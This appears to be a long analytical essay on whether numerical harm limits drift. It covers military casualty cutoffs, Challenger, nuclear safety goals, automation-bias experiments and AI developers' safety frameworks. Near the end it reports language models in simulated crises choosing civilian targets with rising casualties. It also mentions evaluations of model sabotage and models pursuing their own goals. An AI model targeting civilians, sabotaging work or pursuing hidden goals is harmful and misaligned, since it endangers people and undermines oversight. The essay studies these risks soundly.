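Two writers on targeting explain how responsibility can then disappear. Neta Crawford, a political scientist, argues in *Accountability for Killing* (2013) that many civilian deaths are foreseeable results of an army's rules and choice of weapons, so institutions as well as individuals are responsible for them. Craig Jones, a geographer, studied American and Israeli military lawyers in *The War Lawyers* (2020) and found that legal advice helps to make strikes possible as well as restraining them. A cutoff can also have both effects. Under the US procedure, the cutoff determined who made the decision, but War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, describes a strike as allowed to proceed only if the projected harm is below an authorised threshold. Someone who reads the number that way will easily assume that any strike below it is approved.

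Both arguments can be sound, because a number could make a change to the limit easier for people to notice and also easier for a commander to make. In that case, the number would steady the limit only where somebody who notices the change has the power to object.

### Challenger and the estimate of one in 100,000

Limits also move without anyone ordering it. A well-known case is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The morning was unusually cold, and hot gas had leaked past rubber seals, called O-rings, in a joint of one of the shuttle's solid-fuel boosters.

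Before the Challenger disaster, engineers had found seals damaged by gas after earlier shuttle flights, although the design allowed for no damage. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that managers had not knowingly broken the rules. Each time the seals came back damaged, engineers studied the damage, found reasons to think the next flight would be safe and recorded the risk as acceptable. That level of damage became normal, so when a later flight came back with more, they compared it with the last flight instead of the design, and the increase looked small. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance.

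On the evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in the cold. They had very little data to support their concern, and NASA expected numbers in its reviews. The company's managers overruled them. This counts against the argument that numbers steady a limit, because the demand for quantified proof was part of the reason a correct judgement was rejected.

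Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, found that standards had loosened in the same way for other parts of the shuttle. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* describes flight reviews whose criteria showed a "gradually decreasing strictness". On one flight, gas eroded a seal to a depth of a third of its radius. A test had shown that a seal failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman objected that a bridge has no safety factor if a beam cracks under its ordinary load, even if the crack goes only a third of the way through.

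The history of the space shuttle's main engine turbine blades shows how a rule can keep its name while its content changes. NASA originally required two sample engines to run without failure for twice as long as the engine it wanted to certify. It then applied the rule to separate parts instead of whole engines. When inspectors found cracked blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, the original rule would have set the limit at half that time, under 700 seconds, but NASA set it at 1,375. Aviation regulators count a crack as a failure. NASA came to count only a blade that had broken completely, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. The US armed forces' 2015 rule for buildings that soldiers and civilians share also changed what counts and left the cutoff alone, though it may well be an improvement.

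The estimates of risk had moved even further than the rules. Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, and managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched every day for 300 years and expected to lose one shuttle. Earlier solid-fuel rockets had failed far more often, 121 times in almost 2,900 flights. NASA's officials replied that those rockets carried no people, and that with a crew on board the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

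Engineers disagreed about the failure rate of the main engines. The manufacturer's engineers estimated 1 in 10,000, engineers at NASA's Marshall centre 1 in 300, and an independent consultant 1 or 2 in 100. NASA's managers, who had to justify flying, gave an estimate lower than any of these.

Managers could keep their figure because 24 flights without a disaster were consistent with both their estimate and the engineers'. At the engineers' 1 in 100, a run of 24 safe flights has a 79 per cent chance. Challenger was lost on the 25th flight. The chance of losing a shuttle within 25 flights is 22 per cent on the engineers' estimate and about 1 in 4,000 on the managers'. When the programme ended in 2011, two of its 135 flights had been disasters, close to what the engineers had expected.

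A military staff whose strikes rarely produce a confirmed casualty is in the same position as the managers, especially if it seldom checks for casualties. When American investigators undercounted the dead in Tokhar in 2016, they made a warning look like an ordinary result.

One part of the Challenger story supports the argument that a number steadies a limit. NASA had written down its criteria and its reasons for accepting each risk, so Feynman could show how the criteria had slipped, but only after the accident had killed seven people.

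### Pressure toward the edge

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, offered a more general model in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured workers moving within a space with three edges. The organisation runs out of money past the first edge, staff have more work than they can bear past the second, and accidents happen past the third. Managers push people away from financial failure by asking for more output at less cost. Staff move away from overwork by finding easier ways to do the job. Both pressures drive the work toward accidents, and no one may notice, since one person's shortcut does no harm while everybody else's checks still catch the errors.

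Vaughan's theory predicts that a limit slips while nothing seems to go wrong. Rasmussen's predicts that it slips wherever there is pressure, and keeps slipping until something pushes back. He proposed making the edge visible and teaching people to recognise it, and a casualty cutoff can be seen as an attempt at this. But a cutoff marks only a small part of the edge, and under pressure people will cut back on the work that has no number attached. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds checking each target in Gaza. Before the strike on the school in Minab, staff reportedly dismissed warnings about old intelligence for the sake of "expediency". Neither shortcut would have shown up in a casualty cutoff.

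Pressure can also tighten a limit. When Petraeus took command in Afghanistan in 2010, he found that subordinates had been adding restrictions of their own, presumably because commanders got in more trouble for killing civilians than for letting insurgents escape. Rasmussen's model can accommodate this if blame counts as one of the pressures, but normalization of deviance does little to explain why a limit would tighten.

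### A nuclear limit that has lasted since 1986

American nuclear regulation may offer an example of a number that stayed the same. For decades, officials judged reactors to be safe without saying how safe was safe enough. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent panel that advises the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), recommended numerical goals. The NRC adopted them in 1986 after a two-year trial. NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* describes this history.

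The NRC set two health objectives. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 per cent of the risk of dying in all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the plant should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the risk of dying of cancer. In 1990 the NRC also endorsed a benchmark of less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of severe core damage per year of reactor operation, and these figures have not changed since.

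The NRC's health objectives were easier to keep than a casualty cutoff because they did not bind anybody directly. The NRC told its staff not to use them as licensing requirements, since the risk estimates were too uncertain, and instead used them to judge its regulations as a whole. A sample of plants already did better than the objectives, so operators had little to gain from looser ones. The NRC dropped another goal that might have caused more trouble. Its 1986 policy proposed that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but nobody had defined "large". In 1993 the staff found that any definition would make this goal several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives, and the NRC let them stop trying to define it.

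The pressure on the numbers is now much greater. In May 2025 an executive order told the NRC to rewrite its regulations and license reactors faster. The rule for advanced reactors that the NRC completed in March 2026 does not require the health objectives. In its reply to comments on the rule, NRC (2026) calls them one acceptable approach and lets applicants propose other measures of risk, subject to the agency's approval. One commenter objected that such vague requirements would make it harder to ensure that new reactors are as safe as existing ones. Another predicted that applicants would use the 1986 objectives anyway, because developing a new measure takes years.

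The core-damage benchmark may become firmer. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter from July, describes a proposed test for changes that operators make to their plants. Each change could add less than 1 in 2 million to the yearly chance of core damage, and the total would have to stay below 1 in 10,000. Without this cumulative limit, an operator could keep making small changes indefinitely. With it, a plant that starts at 1 in 20,000 could make about 100 changes of nearly the maximum size. Among the bombing campaigns, only Israel's are known to have had a cumulative limit, a daily cap that the army removed in October 2023. But operators could also use the 1 in 10,000 figure, which began as a goal for the whole industry, to work out how much more risk they could each add.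 The committee supports the proposal but warns that the drive for flexibility could create new safety problems and that the quality of the risk estimates matters more once operators rely on them directly.

A rule that the NRC announced in November 2026 confines that committee's reviews to safety-significant matters such as new reactor types, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). Its chairman welcomed the change, but the body that first proposed the safety goals will review fewer of the decisions to which they apply.

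Radiation doses offer the most direct test of whether people use all the exposure a limit allows. For 50 years the NRC has combined a maximum dose with a duty to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable". In July 2026 it proposed to keep the maximum but replace the duty with requirements that grow stricter as doses approach the limit (NRC, 2026). *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026) reports that the NRC expects doses to stay far below the limits, partly because working in areas of high radiation is slow and expensive. In UCS's *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026), Edwin Lyman argues that the proposal would expose people to more radiation to save the industry money.

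The limit for workers is 5 rem a year, but international advisers recommend an average of 2 rem. The NRC once declined to adopt the lower figure, in part because workers were already receiving less than that. If their doses were low because of the duty that the NRC now wants to remove, removing it would also remove that reason for leaving the limit at 5. Kathryn Higley, president of the national council on radiation protection, said the United States may need to adopt the international figure if the duty disappears. If the NRC goes ahead, a few years of dose records should settle the dispute, whereas armies have no comparable records of actual harm.

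The nuclear numbers are unchanged as of December 2026, but the NRC is making one set optional, proposing to drop the requirement to stay well below another, and cutting back independent review.

### The campaigns compared

| Change | Limit before | Limit after | Who changed it | What prompted it | Did anyone check estimates against outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosovo 1999 to Iraq 2003 | 20 deaths | 30 deaths or casualties | Not reported | Not reported; the later war was an invasion | Not routinely |
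| Afghanistan, 2009–10 | Bomb only if there is no other way to protect troops | Bomb homes only under a few conditions; later, determine first that no civilians are present, with exceptions | McChrystal, then Petraeus | Strikes that killed dozens of villagers, and Afghan protests | Apparently not, though a cell counted actual harm |
| Islamic State, 2014–16 | 0 for most targets | 10 in some places | Central Command, by delegation | Slow approvals and harder battles | No |
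| US methodology, 2018 | A casualty cutoff | No cutoff; any limit is in classified orders | Joint Chiefs of Staff | Lessons of the war against Islamic State | No |
| Gaza, October 2023 | Usually 0, rarely up to 10, with a daily cap | 20, with no daily cap | Israel's military leaders | The attack of 7 October | Staff stopped checking for junior targets |
| Gaza, from November 2023 | 20 | About half | Israeli army | Unclear, perhaps American pressure | No sign of it |
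| Iran, 2026 | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | No published comparison |

Where a number increased, it seems to have been raised by order or delegation. This fits the claim that a commander can easily reset a number, but not the slow slide that Vaughan described. That kind of slide appears in the practices around the number, such as the time analysts spend on each target.

The argument that numbers make limits easier to loosen also depends on the premise that judgement without a number is hard to reset. Afghanistan is evidence against that premise. McChrystal and Petraeus gave orders in words, and air strikes killed far fewer civilians in 2010 than in 2009, even though there were more strikes. Part of that improvement came before McChrystal's order, but armies can change their conduct without a numerical limit. A commander could presumably loosen a limit in words as well.

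Tolls also did not generally rise to meet the limit. In Gaza the average toll per target stayed far below the limit of 20, although some strikes reached it. The evidence better supports the prediction that a cutoff rewards low estimates. Before the strike on Hawija, planners under a limit of zero changed the munitions until their model predicted no deaths, and in Gaza a phone count for a whole district replaced someone watching the house. But the cutoff only partly explains the low estimates. The American general who approved the Mosul strike of March 2017 would have known no more about the families in the house without a cutoff.

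The evidence that a number steadies a limit is mixed. Requests did go up the chain of command, but Rumsfeld reportedly approved every one, and so did Austin, by Gersten's account. A lower number does appear to have stopped strikes in Gaza, where one officer complained that a limit of five made attacks on men at home "really difficult". The numbers also let reporters say exactly how far some of the limits had moved, which nobody can do for Iran. But reporters learned of the changes months later, through leaks and interviews, and their reports did not bring the old limits back.

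### Why the cases cannot settle it

None of these wars can be compared with one in which the same army fought the same enemy without a numerical limit. The 1991 Gulf War comes closest to a campaign with no casualty threshold, and it ended with a near-ban on bombing Baghdad, but one short war is weak evidence. Campaigns after 2018 cannot serve as comparisons either, because the classified rules may still contain a number. Defense Daily reported that in 2021 Pentagon officials were still discussing whether to bring back numerical cutoffs or use a level without numbers.

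Porter's theory is another reason to distrust simple comparisons. If armies adopt numbers when outsiders distrust them, the same distrust will also make them choose smaller bombs and ask more questions. A low toll in a war with a cutoff might then result from that distrust rather than from the cutoff. The bias can also run the other way, because commanders raise their limits when they expect hard fighting, and hard fighting kills more people under any rule.

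Casualty totals for whole wars cannot separate these effects. Crawford (2025) reports that civilians made up 68 per cent of casualties in the American war in Iraq and 26 per cent in Afghanistan, but insurgents and sectarian militias did much of the killing in both. The effects can be hard to separate even when the date of an order is known. *Double Standards* (2021), a study of drone strikes in Pakistan after Obama's "near certainty" order, notes that scholars had used the same data to support opposite claims about the order. Whether the order applied in Pakistan is also disputed; Kolenda and colleagues say it did not.

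Laboratory experiments can give people the same decision with and without an estimate, but they can't reproduce the fear and haste of war. The best available test from the wars themselves is probably the drop in Israel's limit from 15 to five after the first week in Gaza, because the enemy, the aircraft and the target lists stayed much the same. If attacks on junior fighters in their homes fell in the days after the drop and rose again when the limit did, the limit was restraining the army. If the attacks continued and the estimates fell instead, officers were working around it. Checking this would require the army to release its daily strike records, with the estimate for each strike.

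## How do people decide when a machine supplies the estimate?

Experimenters can give two groups the same case and show a machine's estimate to only one of them, which is hardly possible in a war. The estimate may change how much harm people expect, change how much expected harm they will accept, or lead them to do what the machine recommends. In a war, any of these three effects could lead to the same strike being approved.

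### How far officers agree without a machine

De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020), in *Unreliable Protection*, tested whether people apply the proportionality rule consistently. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, they questioned 289 academics from 11 countries who work on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 US citizens. Each participant judged how much civilian harm would be legitimate in two wartime scenarios. Unlike the citizens, the academics and officers responded well to the relevant facts, but neither group came close to agreeing on how many deaths were too many.

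In a survey, Israeli officers accepted fewer civilian deaths than American officers did. Three years after the study appeared, Israel's military leaders let mid-ranking officers risk killing 20 civilians per strike, so officers' survey answers may be a poor guide to what their army will order in an emergency.

The disagreement supports one premise of the case for cutoffs, that officers who follow the same wording can reach very different limits. A casualty estimate does not remove the disagreement, because two officers given the same estimate of six can still disagree over whether six is excessive. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, said that nobody can name the coefficient for converting a target's military value into a permitted number of deaths. A follow-up article, *In Bello Proportionality*, questions whether experts can offer practical guidance at all.

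People without a firm number of their own are probably more easily influenced by one they are shown. Psychologists call this influence anchoring, and it occurs even when the number is arbitrary. Twelve deaths might look moderate beside an on-screen cutoff of 20 but extreme beside a cutoff of five.

### Following a machine that is wrong

Automation bias means relying on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, means rejecting the advice when it is better than one's own judgement. Either error can cause deaths. In 1988 the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the airliner down.

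Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found that people deferred very strongly to a robot. In each of 12 rounds of a simulated drone mission, participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked as showing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to recall whether it showed enemies or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, though they did not know this. They could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

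| | Experiment 1, in person | Experiment 2, online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions to kill or spare reversed when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answers that were correct when it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

By the end of the second experiment, people whom the robot contradicted were right less than half the time. They seem to have deferred to the robot more than they were convinced by it. In the first experiment, those who switched were only about 48 per cent confident in their new answer, roughly the same as in the old one. Following the robot was less foolish than the accuracy figures suggest, though. Participants in the second experiment rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, and nobody told them how either had done. If someone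 is right 72 per cent of the time, even a perfect adviser would contradict them in three or four rounds out of 12. The robot, whose advice was random, did so in about six, and participants could easily have blamed their own memory for the difference.

The error rate was much lower in a task where people could check the answer. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. Participants answered, received advice said to come from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the test with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 young, university-educated people from the earlier sample. In the easier rounds, the cadets switched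 to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the comparison group did so in 9 per cent.

Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. For trials in which it was wrong, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. Kahn and colleagues suggest that training may explain the gap. The cadets also scored 77 per cent in practice, against 52 per cent for the public, which is barely better than guessing, but the gap in rates remained when the researchers controlled for practice scores. The cadets were volunteers who had not yet served as officers.

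Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias. That figure is doubtful. The researchers counted anyone who did not switch after correct advice as rejecting it. They say they used only trials in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but their totals of 1,592 and 516 are close to the number expected if they had included every easy round with AI advice (roughly 1,560 and 524). If they did include every such round, many of the participants counted as averse had simply kept a first answer that was already correct.

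Neither experiment measured a limit on harm, since participants never had to decide how many deaths a target was worth. The memory task is probably the better guide to casualty estimates. Cadets in the other experiment could check an answer by comparing a wing with a picture, but an officer given an estimate of three casualties usually cannot see into the house to check it.

### Serving soldiers and language models

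The study closest to real targeting suggests the opposite. *AI for Military Support* (2026), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, reproduces the abstract of a study in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a detailed replica of an AI targeting aid. Over two experiments, the researchers found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when collateral damage was high. Features that explained the AI's recommendations reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluations.

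This is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically obey a targeting machine. It is hard to reconcile with the account of the officer who said he gave each name on Lavender's list about 20 seconds, but both may be true, because a participant in an experiment has no commander demanding more targets. Kahn and colleagues also point out that an army can order its staff to trust a system more than it deserves, in which case the fault lies with the order, not the operator's psychology.

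Soldiers who become more averse to a machine's recommendations as the expected toll rises could be reluctant to kill civilians rather than distrustful of the machine. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to compare the machine's recommendations with identical ones from a human. If the explanations given with the recommendations persuaded soldiers to accept more high-toll strikes, the soldiers may have thought harder and still approved more harm.

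In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) varied the features of hypothetical military AI systems to learn which ones American officers trust. The study did not measure how much harm the officers would accept.

An automated adviser's recommendations can also imply a tolerance for harm, and that tolerance can change. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), three language models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, acted as governments in 90 simulated crises. Every model sometimes chose civilian targets, and the average simulated casualty value of their strikes rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. The increase might reflect a worsening war, in which a larger toll could bring a larger advantage. No human took part, and newer models have since replaced all three. But an officer who deferred to such an adviser would come to accept more harm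 without deciding to.

### Does a displayed estimate change the limit?

A judge who sees a low risk score might release a defendant whom they would otherwise have jailed. The judge may now think the defendant less dangerous, or may be willing to accept more danger. Comparing decisions made with and without an estimate cannot show which of these changed the decision.

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2020) measured people's estimates of risk separately from their decisions. They recruited 2,140 Americans online and assigned them either criminal defendants to release or jail before trial, or applicants for government home-improvement loans to approve or reject. Half of the participants saw a risk score from an algorithm. Within each half, a quarter estimated the risk that each person posed, and the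 rest made the decisions. The estimates show what the deciders probably believed, without prompting them to think about risk.

In the loans task, seeing the score lowered people's average estimate of the risk of default from 38.5 to 24.3 per cent and made their estimates more accurate. Green and Chen calculate that rejections would have fallen from about 22 to 15 per cent if only beliefs had changed, but the rejection rate stayed at about 23 per cent. An applicant with a perceived risk of 30 per cent had an 8.7 per cent chance of rejection from people who saw no score and an 18.8 per cent chance from people who did.

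Participants who saw the score changed their limit without noticing. They gave more weight to risk in their decisions, yet afterwards expressed less support for basing decisions on risk. Green and Chen think the score made risk more prominent in people's minds. It is also possible that both groups turned down roughly the riskiest fifth of applicants, whatever scale the risks were on. This would matter for armies, because if a new method halved every casualty estimate, officers who compare strikes with one another might still refuse about the same share, while a written cutoff would let more strikes through.

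In the pretrial task, the score made people more sensitive to differences in risk. It lowered the chance of detention by 6.3 percentage points at a perceived risk of 30 per cent and raised it by 8.7 points at 60 per cent. Part of this could be a statistical effect. When people have all seen the same number, their private estimates differ less, so their decisions follow the average estimate more closely even if nobody's limit has changed. The loans result is harder to explain this way.

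Both shifts made people pay more attention to the harm shown. By the same logic, a casualty estimate on a screen should make officers more careful about civilians, which would support the claim that a number keeps a limit stable. A score for how likely a man is to be a fighter should have the opposite effect, since it draws attention to the target. But Green and Chen's participants were laypeople who made 30 simulated decisions, based on the records of real defendants and borrowers, in about 19 minutes, and their screens showed no cutoff. The experiment therefore does not show whether officers anchor on the permitted number.

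### Judges, immigration officers and caseworkers

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes the first field experiment with such scores, in which a judge received risk scores and a recommendation in randomly chosen real cases. According to a later analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), a fixed formula combines three scores with the jurisdiction's resources and its tolerance for misbehaviour, then recommends either cash bail or release without a deposit. Part of the limit on acceptable harm is therefore built into the tool, as it is in the French armed forces' tolerances for harm. The trial can show whether the scores and recommendation together changed the judge's decisions, but not whether they changed the judge's beliefs or limits, because judges do not record how risky they think each defendant is.

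Judges given risk scores have often kept their own limits on acceptable harm. Green and Chen cite evaluations from several parts of the United States in which judges overrode many recommendations to release, so detention rates were much higher than expected. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) found that judges in pretrial hearings cited the scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. These judges did not defer to the scores, and it is not clear that the scores changed their minds.

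Child welfare caseworkers were also selective about scores. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) used transcripts of caseworkers' discussions to show that they paid attention to extreme scores and disregarded those in the middle of the range. If officers behave similarly, an estimate of zero or 40 will influence them, but an estimate of four will not unless a cutoff of three forces them to act on it.

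The case most like a changing military limit comes from US immigration detention. *Risk Assessment as Policy* studied a tool that advises officers whether to detain or release people. After 5 June 2017, the tool recommended detention much more often. Officers disagreed with it slightly more, but their supervisors became more likely to overrule them when they chose release. If the change came from new settings in the tool and not from a different mix of people, the institution changed its limit by changing the software, and most staff followed its recommendations. The argument for casualty cutoffs assumes that referring a decision to senior staff adds a check on the estimate, but here senior staff sided with the tool against the officers who doubted it.

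### An experiment on drift

None of these experiments follows one institution for months while pressure on it grows. The immigration records span a longer period, but nobody assigned the change at random. Time could matter a great deal. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. If a casualty program is right for three months, its users may stop checking it in the fourth. An effect could also fade as people return to old habits. A 20-minute session would not detect either change.

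A better test would put serving targeting officers in small cells for a six-month exercise in which every cell judged the same invented strikes. One group of cells would get images, intelligence and the proportionality rule in words. A second would also get software that estimates casualties, and a third would get the software and a cutoff. The cells with software would choose its inputs, such as the number of people in a house. After two months, the organisers would demand more targets per day from every cell.

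Each cell would judge the same strike in the first, third and sixth months, with the map and names altered. If a cell refused it in the first month and approved it in the sixth, either its limit or its beliefs about the casualties would have changed. To tell which, the organisers could borrow Green and Chen's method and have other officers in each cell forecast the casualties without deciding on the strike. A few strikes would carry deliberately wrong estimates, to measure how much officers defer to them. In the third group, a cell might never exceed its cutoff while its estimates for the repeated strikes fell month by month. It could then approve strikes it would once have refused without breaking its written limit.

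Such an exercise is feasible. Suppose that the change in approval of the repeated strikes varies between cells with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. Having the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two groups would then take about 23 cells in each. With four officers per cell, the three groups would need 276 people. This is far fewer than the Israeli experiments used, though each participant would be needed for much longer.

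The exercise would still leave out the fear and anger that Israeli officers described after 7 October, and nobody would die if a cell got careless. It could show how routine and workload weaken a limit, but not how leaders behave when they decide to raise one overnight.

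## Have AI developers' own risk thresholds held?

Since 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all rewritten the policies that set how capable a model may become before they must protect it better or hold it back. They have mostly kept their existing safeguards but weakened their promises about later, more capable models. The clearest case was in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. Anyone can compare the old and new policies because the companies publish their limits and log the changes, which nobody outside the Pentagon can do for the Iran war.

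### How a safety framework works

These policies are called frontier safety frameworks. Staff run evaluations to test what a model can do, for example whether it can guide a novice through making a pathogen. They compare the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the company has said it will need stronger safeguards. Someone then judges whether the remaining risk is low enough to go ahead.

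Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold at models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic runs filters that block dangerous answers, searches for ways around the filters, and protects the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) from theft. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.

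A capability threshold resembles a casualty cutoff, but developers compare it with an evaluation of what a model can do instead of an estimate of how many people it will hurt, and crossing it brings in more safeguards instead of a more senior approver. A risk threshold would limit how likely and how severe harm may be. In US aviation, for example, a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should happen at most once in a billion flight-hours. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend that companies set risk thresholds, use them to help decide where to set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds until estimates of AI risk improve.

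Suppose a company will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model causes an attack killing 1,000 people. It believes that two groups a year will attempt such an attack, and that the model's help would raise each group's chance of success by half a percentage point. The added risk is about 1 per cent a year, 100 times the limit. Filters that block 99 per cent of the help bring the risk to the limit. If they block only 95 per cent, the company may not know that the risk is five times the limit.

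Koessler and colleagues see this uncertainty as the main reason not to base any decision on a risk threshold alone. Setting a limit in advance stops a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable, but it also gives the company a reason to find less risk. The estimates involve so much judgement that a company could produce the result it wanted "with an added veneer of plausibility". The planners of the Hawija strike had a similar incentive to find less risk.

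Risk limits in other industries vary too widely to give AI developers an obvious figure to copy. According to a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

### What the law counts as a catastrophe

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act both quantify catastrophic harm, as does the 2025 edition of OpenAI's framework.

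| Definition | Deaths or serious injuries | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025 | 100 or more | At least $1 billion |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars |

Killing 200 people with a model's help would be a catastrophe under California law, but not "severe harm" as OpenAI defined it. Anthropic gives no figure and uses "catastrophic risk" for threats such as human extinction or the destabilisation of global systems. It covers the legal definitions in a separate compliance document.

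The figures in SB 53 specify which dangers a developer must plan for but not how likely such an event may be, so they supply only half of a risk threshold. Large developers must publish a framework, follow it, and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. A company can therefore legally loosen its own thresholds if it explains why. New York's bill originally went further and barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, which contains no such ban.

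SB 53 also counts harm per incident, much as a casualty cutoff applies per strike. If a model contributed to 100 separate poisonings with 40 victims each, 4,000 people would be harmed, but none of the poisonings would meet the law's definition of a catastrophe.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, has more requirements on acceptable risk but sets no numerical limits. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, explain why they consider the risk at a given tier acceptable, leave a safety margin, and not proceed if the risk is unacceptable. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's comparison of old and new policies for the Centre for the Governance of AI, the companies' own frameworks served as a foundation for all of these rules. Koessler and colleagues also worked at the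 Centre.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023. The table lists the main changes since then, based on the company's list of versions (Anthropic, 2026) and Williams and Freund's comparison.

| Date | Change | What moved | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full evaluations every six months instead of three | Estimate | Looser |
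| October 2024 | Wider exception if rivals lack safeguards | Scope | Looser |
| May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Scope | Looser |
| February 2026 | No commitment to pause; lower threshold for automated research removed | Threshold | Looser |
| February 2026 | Regular Risk Reports, which also cover some unreleased models | Scope | Tighter |
| April 2026 | Trust may request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Approver | Tighter |

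Some of the loosened commitments have reasonable explanations. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late. It also extended the three-month interval between evaluations, partly because the deadline had led to rushed tests. In the same policy revision, it replaced tests specified in advance with a written argument that a model was far enough from a threshold, saying that fixed tests could miss new dangers or be too cautious. That is probably right, but a written argument is easier to adjust than a test with a pass mark.

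The insider change narrowed the security standard eight days before Anthropic first put it into effect, for Claude Opus 4. The company applied the standard before it had to, as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for weapons.

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fall behind. The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund note that many people still took the pledge as binding and that Anthropic did not correct them.

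On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached a threshold called AI R&D-4, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. But Anthropic wrote that ruling out this ability was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took assessments "more subjective than we would like". If the model had reached the threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a documented case that it had identified and mitigated the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold in the third version of the policy and kept only a higher one.

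Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so the public still got much of the analysis, but the company no longer had to show that the risk was acceptable before it went ahead. It now recommends that the whole industry make a "strong argument" for safety at the higher threshold, but does not promise to do so alone.

Anthropic's main reason for loosening its limit is competition. It argues that if one developer paused while others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic acknowledged in the new policy that this situation had not yet arisen, so it was acting on what it expected its rivals to do.

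Anthropic's other reason for the change is a problem that Koessler and colleagues had warned of. Under the old policy, the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because it would then have to add expensive safeguards or even pause. Removing those requirements should make its estimates more honest, but it also means that honest estimates restrain the company less.

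The policy still commits Anthropic to delay development if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model as capable as its own, or strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety. Neither condition is met if even one close competitor can't make that case.

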